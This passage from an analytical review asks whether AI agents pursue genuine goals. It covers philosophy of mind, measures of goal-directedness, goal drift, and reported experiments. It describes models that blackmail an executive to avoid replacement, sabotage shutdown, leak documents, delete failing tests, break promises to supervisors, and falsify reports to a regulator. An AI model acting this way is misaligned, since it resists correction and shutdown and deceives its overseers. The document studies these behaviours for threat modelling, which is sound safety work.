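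Dennett prefers to compare beliefs to centers of gravity. An object's center of gravity isn't one of its parts, but engineers need it. Peter Smith objected that centers of gravity are only useful fictions, while Fred Dretske said they are real and thought he was disagreeing with Dennett.

Dennett argues that a pattern can be a cause, which would let a goal of this kind explain a deletion. He gives the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its words will matter more than changing its color. The sign's meaning makes a difference that experiments can test, which is ordinary evidence of a cause.

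That is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the system has a genuine goal. The effect of a change in wording shows that something in the system responds to meaning, but not whether that something is one internal state or many separate habits. Developers might be able to find and disable a single state that drives an agent's cheating, but if the cheating comes from a hundred habits, removing one would leave the rest.

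### Language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the idea that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on human meaning without adding any. They think this idea can account for a lot of new text, but is harder to apply when a model coins a name for something new, since no human author ever used the name. The problem would go away if the model had its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and interpretationists can say that it does. But Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this view even very simple creatures can have such states, without consciousness or intelligence. An interpretationist who says that a chatbot has desires is therefore claiming much less than most people would assume.

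In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look beyond predictive success to internal representations and dispositions to act. Drawing on research into the inner workings of models, they argue that language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation. Whether the models have dispositions to act is a separate question, since a model could represent a chessboard perfectly without trying to win.

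Functionalism is easiest to defend for AI agents that keep written records. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents whose files list their beliefs, desires and plans in plain English. The surrounding software determines how a language model uses each file to decide what to do, which gives the entries their causal roles. Anyone can check those roles by editing a file and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. However, people wrote most of the goals in such files. Goals that nobody assigned matter more to a threat model, and the agent that deleted the test presumably had no written instruction to do so.

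The language model at the center of such an agent may predict what a character with a certain goal would do without having that goal itself, as the role-play view suggests. Block describes a similar case, in which a robot contains a full description of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would do next. Block thinks the robot simulates your thoughts without thinking them, but admits that the argument for this is incomplete.

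Cappelen and Dever make the boldest claim in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes and criticizes this thesis. Cappelen and Dever accuse many skeptics of fallaciously moving from "a language model predicts text" to "a language model *just* predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill, for example, is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also money. They also reject the argument that a model's mistakes prove it has no mind, since children and adults make plenty of strange mistakes too.

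Both points are sound, but they only rebut bad arguments against AI minds. Cappelen and Dever base their positive case on everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question, and a skeptic like Bender would say that people make such observations because they imagine a speaker behind the text. Cappelen and Dever also say they are not functionalists, and they deny that studying a model's internal workings can reveal its mental states. Goldstein and Levinstein rely on that kind of study, so even the philosophers most sympathetic to AI minds disagree about what would count as evidence.

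On the other side, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words need certain kinds of intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Even if they are right, a computer will still run an agent's commands. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between behavior, internal representations and mechanisms, and notes that there is little evidence so far on how memory, tools and the ability to act affect a model's cognitive status.

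### What a defender may assume

The intentional stance justifies reasoning as if an AI system had goals, wherever the predictions hold up. It doesn't establish that the system has genuine goals unless one also accepts interpretationism, and Block's machine is a strong reason not to. That justification is enough for a threat model, because its purpose is to anticipate harm. Someone who doubts that the system has genuine goals can use the same threat model. Dennett pointed out that the predictions about a chess computer are the same whether we attribute to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

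The intentional stance can be used alongside the other two. In Dennett's account, the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Similarly, a security team deciding which files to lock might assume that an agent wants its tests to pass. Explaining why the agent behaves that way requires the design stance, and the answer may lie in how its developers rewarded it. Dennett compares explanations that stop at beliefs and desires to a loan, which someone has to repay by showing how the system works.

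Predictive success also doesn't show where a goal came from. Block describes a player who faces two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Treating the player as a chess genius would predict the games well, even though all the skill belongs to the grandmasters. Similarly, an agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions is easy to predict if we treat it as wanting to steal data, but the goal is the hacker's.

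Evidence about a system's internal workings is most valuable when its behavior doesn't show whether its goal is harmless or dangerous. An agent that wants to help and one that wants to seem helpful while someone is checking may behave identically in every test they recognize as a test. To tell them apart, a defender would have to test the agent when it has no sign that anyone is checking, or find a difference inside the model.

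## Can goal-directedness be measured from behavior?

Researchers can measure how well a particular goal predicts a system's choices, and how much of its ability a system uses when given a goal. Both scores depend on what the researcher chooses beforehand, such as which outcomes to look at. Neither shows whether the goal is harmful, and a system that scores highly in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

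### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how well Dennett's intentional stance works for a given system and goal. It represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. The system's goal-directedness toward that function is how much better than chance one can predict its choices by assuming it optimizes the function.

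Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right, the mouse can tell which, and it moves either toward the cheese or away from it. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. An observer scores it in four steps:

1. Choose a goal to test. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
2. Work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at each level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. Apart from the level of success, each prediction is as random as possible, hence the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.
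3. Keep the prediction that best fits the real mouse.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of pure guessing.

For a single choice among $n$ options, the score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behavior, $d$ is its choice in situation $s$, and $U$ is the utility function. $\pi_\beta$ is the predicted behavior, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the predicted behavior favors options with high utility. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over the system's actual choices. For a series of choices, the terms for each choice are added together.

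For this mouse, the best prediction is that it will go toward the cheese 80% of the time, so the score is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The score measures the evidence that a mouse is seeking the cheese rather than moving at random. For example, a mouse that seeks the cheese 80% of the time is about 47 times as likely as a randomly moving mouse to go toward it in exactly 16 of 20 trials.

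A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistent avoidance as equally good evidence of a goal. This could badly mislead someone scoring a coding agent. If we treat each ImpossibleBench run as one choice between cheating and not cheating, GPT-5's score for passing the tests rises from 0.41 to 0.64 when the stricter instruction cuts its cheating from 92% to 1%. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative whenever a system does worse at the goal than chance. GPT-5 would then score −0.64 under the stricter instruction.

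Scores also depend on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents that had to cross a small grid beside a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, the agents still behaved optimally, but their score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of behaving now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for the goal. Similarly, a coding agent that passes a test almost any code would pass gives little evidence of having a goal.

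When observers don't know a system's goal, they can score the system against many utility functions and keep the highest result. But any consistent behavior will perfectly fit a utility function that rewards the system for doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the outcomes that the utility functions can reward. They add that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. An analyst would do better to score an agent on what happens to the computers it works on, such as whether a file still exists at the end.

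### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low MEG score even if it did its best to find the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

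$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $R$ is an average result on the task. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random choices would achieve, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities.

Suppose a model has to stack two of four blocks into the tallest possible tower. Two blocks chosen at random give a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model measured the blocks as well as it can, it would average 16.8 cm, but it actually averages 16.35 cm. Its score is $1.35/1.8 = 0.75$. A less capable model that can average only 16.2 cm, and does, scores 1, even though its towers are shorter on average.

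To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers tested each ability separately and simulated what a model with those abilities would achieve on the whole task. They used four tasks with three to five blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest two-block tower, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
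- **Plan and execute:** divide the blocks and also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

In March and April 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. None was fully goal-directed on every task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models often took too few measurements. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, but averaging nine readings reduces the typical error to 0.3 cm. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably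 take more measurements.

The scores measured more than performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects a lasting trait of each model. In another task, the tower collapsed partway through and the models could give up or rebuild it. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher scores tended to rebuild more. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

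*GDM paper*, a short online review, interprets the same results more favorably. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the test is mostly too easy to distinguish future models from these. It also says the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into subtasks. But it suggests a good use for the measure in safety testing, where an unexpectedly low score could be a sign that a model is deliberately underperforming.

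For a threat model, the main limitation, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measure effort only toward the goal in the prompt. Models may also have learned other goals in training, such as finishing quickly. A model that measures each block only once might be putting little effort into the tower because it is trying hard to keep its answers short. A defender worries most about goals that nobody assigned, and this method can't score a model on those because no prompt states them. The defender also needs to know $R_{\text{actual}}$ itself, since a very capable agent at half effort can do more damage than a weak one at full effort.

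### Mazes with useless keys

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both a model's behavior and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had to navigate to a goal square in 300 grids, with ten attempts at each. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open floors to mazes, and the model always saw the whole grid.

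The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave a grid as hard as before, and none made a statistically significant difference. This is evidence that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than to familiar layouts.

The model was less robust to objects that only looked like goals. In one maze, it had to pick up a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when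 there was no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If they are right, an assigned goal can predict nearly all of an agent's moves but miss the ones a defender cares about. An agent told to tidy a server might pick up a password it doesn't need because passwords are usually useful. A tester could check for this by leaving an unneeded password in view.

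To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70–75% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

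That conclusion is plausible, but some of the matches may be coincidences. The figure was highest (88.4%) in fairly open grids, where several moves are often equally good, and lowest (37.4%) in mazes. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one.

### From reading a goal to changing it

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues could change a model's moves by swapping in activations from a grid where the goal or agent was somewhere else, but only if they replaced the activations in every layer at once. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could predict quite well how settled a model was on its next action, but changing the same internal state didn't reliably steer the action. The researchers caution that other changes might have worked.

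*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers asked a coding model to write programs with two to four steps, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads whose combined output represented the upcoming step. Attention heads are parts of the model that move information from one place in the text to another. Just before the model began writing a step, the researchers could turn this output into a correct description of the step about 90% of the time. When they transplanted the output into a program in a different language, the model usually wrote code for the same step in that language.

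The transplanted state clearly helped cause the behavior, and it led to different code where different code was needed. This meets much of the standard for a genuine goal. But the prompt assigned these goals, which were small and lasted only a few lines of code each. The evidence also suggests that the model repeatedly recovered its goal from the prompt instead of retaining it. Sen Sharma and colleagues add that models of this size did not reliably persist with a step when they met obstacles, and such persistence matters most to a defender.

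### A missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They start with three variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse:

- **No cheese:** the mouse may be looking for cheese, but there isn't any.
- **The cheese-craving stone:** a stone takes the place of the mouse and can't move.
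- **The black hole collector:** a black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

In all three cases, nothing distinguishes the best possible behavior from random behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard worry that any agent would then count as goal-directed toward things it can't influence.

The original definition already handles these cases. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores zero for a utility function that its choices can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may handle the stone, but think the result for the black hole depends on how the model is set up. The formula gives zero there too, as long as both moves are worth the same to the mouse, because every value of $\beta$ then predicts random movement, which is no better than guessing. They also object that zero is the highest possible score in a grid without cheese,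 so every behavior there is equally goal-directed. That is true but harmless, since an analyst would read a zero as no evidence of a goal.

A different weakness is that the measure can miss goal-directed behavior when the thing sought is absent. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores zero, although "it is looking for cheese" would predict its movements well. Likewise, an AI agent that searched a server for passwords would score zero for obtaining them if the server held none. Testers can solve this by planting a fake password on the server.

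Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are harder to answer. One is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. These goals all predict the same run, so they get the same score. Testers can separate any two, for example by offering the mouse bread, but there is always a finer distinction they haven't tested.

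The other objection is that mice may respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have failed to smell it. MacDermott and colleagues' formula assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. Methods from game theory can handle several agents, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits their use for scoring large groups of agents working together.

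Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system helps. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and couldn't use probes to identify which task a network had learned from its connection strengths. This shows that different networks can do the same task in different ways, but goals may still be detectable within a single network. Sen Sharma and colleagues' transplants are evidence that some are.

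### Does it matter that the observer chooses?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar view with a different argument. One can describe anything as if it had a goal, including Dennett's lectern or a rock rolling downhill. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is arbitrary. The observer also has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which changes in behavior count as adapting.

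The choice can change a MEG score a great deal. An agent that always deletes a failing test scores 0.69 for getting rid of it if the observer counts two options, deleting it or not. If the observer counts eight options, of which only deletion removes the test, the same behavior scores $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. A standard that classified any system with a MEG score above 1 as a threat actor would therefore need to specify the options and outcomes too.

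This does little harm to a threat model, which needs only predictions. A security team has a reason for its choice of frame, because it already knows what it wants to protect. It can also check on new runs how well a goal, such as getting certain passwords, predicts what the agent does. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness for prediction as one principle for choosing a frame, and Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating the scores as practical tools.

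Their conclusion counts against anyone who offers a high score as proof of a genuine goal, but MacDermott and colleagues don't make that claim. They say their score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right outcome.

### Harmful goals and useful steps

Neither formula refers to harm. An agent that always protects a customer database and one that always leaks it could both get the maximum score. Whether a high score indicates harm depends on which outcome the analyst chose to test, so an analyst who tests only for the assigned goal won't find a separate harmful one.

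The scores can't reliably separate aims from means either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, an agent that can finish its job only by getting an administrator's password will score at least as highly for getting the password as for finishing the job. This helps defenders, who can look for evidence in the early steps without knowing the final aim. But it also means that a high score for a harmful outcome doesn't show that the agent was aiming at harm, as malicious intent would require.

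Behavior may not even show whether an agent expects to do harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that chooses the best action according to its own internal model of the world. Suppose it prescribes a treatment that helps 60% of patients instead of one that helps 40%, and nothing else is known about the patients. The agent would make this choice under either of two beliefs. If it believes the stronger treatment helps everyone the weaker one would, it expects to harm nobody. If it believes the two treatments help entirely different people, it expects to leave 40% of patients worse off.

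### Outside the test

A goal that predicts an agent's behavior in one setting can stop doing so when the context changes. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" in simulated tasks and found that every agent they tested drifted more when tasks were long and other goals competed for its attention. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models. They told agents to maximize a fund's profits while messages and news pressed them to invest in low-emission companies instead. They scored drift as

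$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A - M}{T},$$

where $A$ is the money in investments that serve the assigned goal, $M$ the money in investments that work against it, and $T$ the total budget. An agent that puts \$80 of its \$100 in the right stocks and \$20 in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 rounds, all the newer models stayed at or very near zero drift. But several of them drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the assigned goal, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. A company whose agents take over one another's unfinished work couldn't rely on the results of the first test.

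An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after its instructions change. In another experiment, the researchers changed the system prompt halfway through, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. It isn't clear whether they missed the change or gave more weight to their earlier behavior. Either way, an operator who had changed the goal would have been mistaken about what the agent was doing.

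Bellot and colleagues show that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. In one of their examples, a medical AI has learned from experience that treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B helps 60%, and how these results vary with blood pressure. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has seen, and no amount of data from the original patients can show which one it has. Under one model, A would help 20% of the new patients and B 80%, so the AI would choose B. Under the other, A would help 80% and B 40%, so it would choose A.

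A more general proof covers cases where the AI knows that something has changed but not how. In these cases, observers can't rule out any decision, however much of the AI's past behavior they have seen. They can predict more when the change is specific, especially if the new conditions were common in the earlier data. Testing the AI in several environments also narrows the possibilities.

These results assume that observers know what the agent is trying to achieve. If it has instead learned a goal of its own, and nobody knows how that goal relates to the one in the records, observers again can't rule anything out from its past behavior. Defenders face this problem with a misaligned agent. But the theorems concern what observers can rule out with certainty, and defenders are rarely certain about human attackers either. An agent that has gone around a blocked route in 600 of 1,000 varied tests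 will probably do it again, even though no theorem guarantees it.

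## Do experiments show pursued goals, imitation or error?

Experiments have found all three, in different models and situations. Some misbehavior disappears when researchers clarify the instructions, and some varies so much from run to run that no goal would explain it. The best evidence of a pursued goal comes from a model that OpenAI was training. Its behavior depended more and more on what it believed would earn a high score. There is much less evidence that any model has a harmful goal of its own that it carries from one situation to another.

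### Five explanations of one threat

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that a manager plans to replace it, and it threatens the manager. At least five explanations would fit, and they differ in what should make the behavior stop:

| Explanation | Why the agent made the threat | What should change the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable goal** | It was trying to stay in operation, as it would anywhere | Very little, since it will look for another way if one fails |
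| **Reward-seeking** | Training taught it to do whatever it expects to score well | A change in what it believes earns a high score |
| **Role** | The situation resembled a thriller, and it played the part of the AI | A duller story containing the same conflict |
| **Misread instruction** | It took its assigned task to matter more than anything else | A clearer statement of priorities |
| **Inconsistent error** | Something went wrong in that run | Running the same situation again |

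More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a role can include a goal, and a model might seek reward to achieve something else. Researchers can't tell the explanations apart from one incident, so they have to change one feature of the situation at a time and count how often the behavior occurs.

### Lessons from ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that research on misbehaving models often fails to do this. They compare research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

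The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything another chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. In one 16-sign "sentence," Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. He may simply have kept signing until food arrived.

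Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming, one of which is that it relies on anecdotes. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions. A study of chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, although a model might just have played badly. They do accept the study's main result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

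Their third complaint is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In many experiments, researchers give a model one goal, hint at a conflicting one and report that the model sometimes switches. If a model were told to recommend one dessert, learned that another was better and wavered between them, the experiment would have the same structure, but nobody would consider the model's behavior a threat to humanity.

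Finally, they think researchers exaggerate their findings. A model that can distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use can't necessarily detect when it is being tested itself.

They accept that words for mental states are hard to avoid and sometimes reasonable, but want researchers to check what each word implies. Deception, for instance, requires a system to give false information while keeping an accurate representation of the facts. Researchers who can't show that should be careful about saying a model deceived anyone. They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

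Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows scheming is impossible, and they don't call it unlikely in future models. Training with badly specified rewards often produces unwanted behavior, and the human writing that models learn from contains plenty of schemes to copy.

One reply is that whether an experiment needs controls depends on its purpose. Measuring how often models blackmail people requires a control condition, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a developer's claim that its model never does so. The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring for a company that uses AI agents. The company deals almost entirely with one character, the helpful assistant that the developer trained the model to play, and needs to know what that character will do, whoever the "actor" is.

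The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro replies more generally that people can fall into a "mimicry trap", in which they admit that a performance looks intelligent but dismiss it as imitation because they have already assumed that the performer can't be intelligent. His examples include the eighteenth-century reception of the Black American poet Phillis Wheatley. Someone who would describe any possible result as role-play has fallen into this trap. Summerfield and colleagues avoid it by saying what evidence they want: measured rates, proper controls and tests in many different situations.

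### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is one of the studies they criticize. Researchers had 16 models from several developers play an email agent called Alex at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. Emails in Alex's inbox showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive would replace Alex that day with a model that shared this outlook, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried it in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Qwen3-235B in 9%.

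The researchers then varied the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. With neither present, no model blackmailed anyone, so random error is a poor explanation for the high rates. To test the threat without a conflict, they gave Alex no assigned goal and a replacement with the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero. The same act therefore seems to have had different causes in the two models, since only GPT-4.1 needed a conflict over its assigned goal. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude's behavior came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the setup.

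In another experiment, Alex could leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared its assigned goal. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, in four pairs of opposites. It leaked documents in some runs under every goal, from 84% for promoting individual autonomy to 2% for putting ethical principles first. Because it leaked for opposite goals, it was probably not serving a goal of its own. It adopted the goal in the prompt and sometimes pursued it at the company's expense.

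A misunderstanding doesn't explain the results well either. The researchers added explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, which reduced the misbehavior but came nowhere near stopping it.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. Its output described the situation as real in 107 of 500 runs, and it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. In the 324 runs where its output described the situation as a test, it blackmailed in 6.5%. A model with a stable goal might behave well when it takes the situation to be a test, but so might a reward-seeker, or a model playing an AI that behaves well in tests. The comparison is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because the researchers didn't control which runs the model labeled real, and something else in a run could have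 led to both the label and the blackmail.

The same doubt applies to a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be following patterns in human data or have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Telling these explanations apart would require something like the dessert test, with the same conflict in a story without lives or friendships.

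Anthropic says it designed the scenarios to make harm the only way to succeed, and revised the prompts to make misbehavior by two of its own models more likely. The blackmail rates therefore aren't estimates of how often models would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The results show that a model can choose a harmful method nobody requested, which is enough to justify including that possibility in a threat model.

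### Shutting down in the middle of a math test

In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that when the instructions asked models to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied.

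These results look like evidence of a drive to survive. But the models had two instructions that conflicted, since shutting down would prevent them from finishing the math. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined this in *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the test:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
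|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that the shutdown takes priority over the math | 100% |
| Same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has finished the math | 100% |

The 7% figure is higher than the true rate of resistance because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. With the clearest instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version.

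We would expect this pattern from a misread instruction. Gemini's written reasoning also supports this explanation. In 89% of the runs where the model was instructed to comply but didn't, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers compare this to an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game early and suspects a trick. They conclude that the test shows a risk of accidents more than a model pursuing its own agenda.

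Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. This sensitivity to wording is evidence against a strong survival drive, though a weak preference for staying on could still exist.

Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If a model resists with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no resistance in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. That chance stays above 5% as long as

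$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the the true failure rate could still plausibly be almost 0.3%, or almost 3,000 failures in a million sessions.

In the comments on *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one of the researchers called a model that takes its goals from prompts "a powerful and dangerous tool" and one that carries its goals across situations "a dangerous agent in its own right". A critic replied that the risk would be about the same if a model worked out again in every session that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. The critic is right that a threat model should include both kinds of AI. But the remedies differ, because an operator may be able to override a prompted goal by adding a sentence to the prompt.

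### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to aim at the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test for this. The authors, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of its training. Their method has four steps:

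1. Generate thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbooks according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents until it treats the claims as true.
3. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognize that as a test. They also kept descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents, so that the copies couldn't imitate them.

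In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Changing the belief therefore multiplied the late version's odds of breaking the promise by

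$$\frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68,$$

compared with about 2 for the early version. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, as if it already expected a reward for finishing. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

They also taught the models that different parties preferred different coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European Union law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but did less well with a model trained to please users.

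This experiment is better evidence of a pursued goal than the blackmail experiments. It has a hypothesis, matched conditions and measured rates, which Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Both copies were given the same task and story, so a role suggested by the prompt or a misread instruction can't easily explain the difference. The model's actions also changed with its beliefs, as functionalists would expect of a real desire.

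The result has limits. These versions of o3 had no safety training. The documents may have favored one party in an unnoticed way, and those about honesty described situations similar to the test. The trend was also weaker in some coding tasks than in others. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as specific to a kind of situation, so a model could seek reward when writing code but not in ordinary conversation.

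### Harm from inconsistent agents

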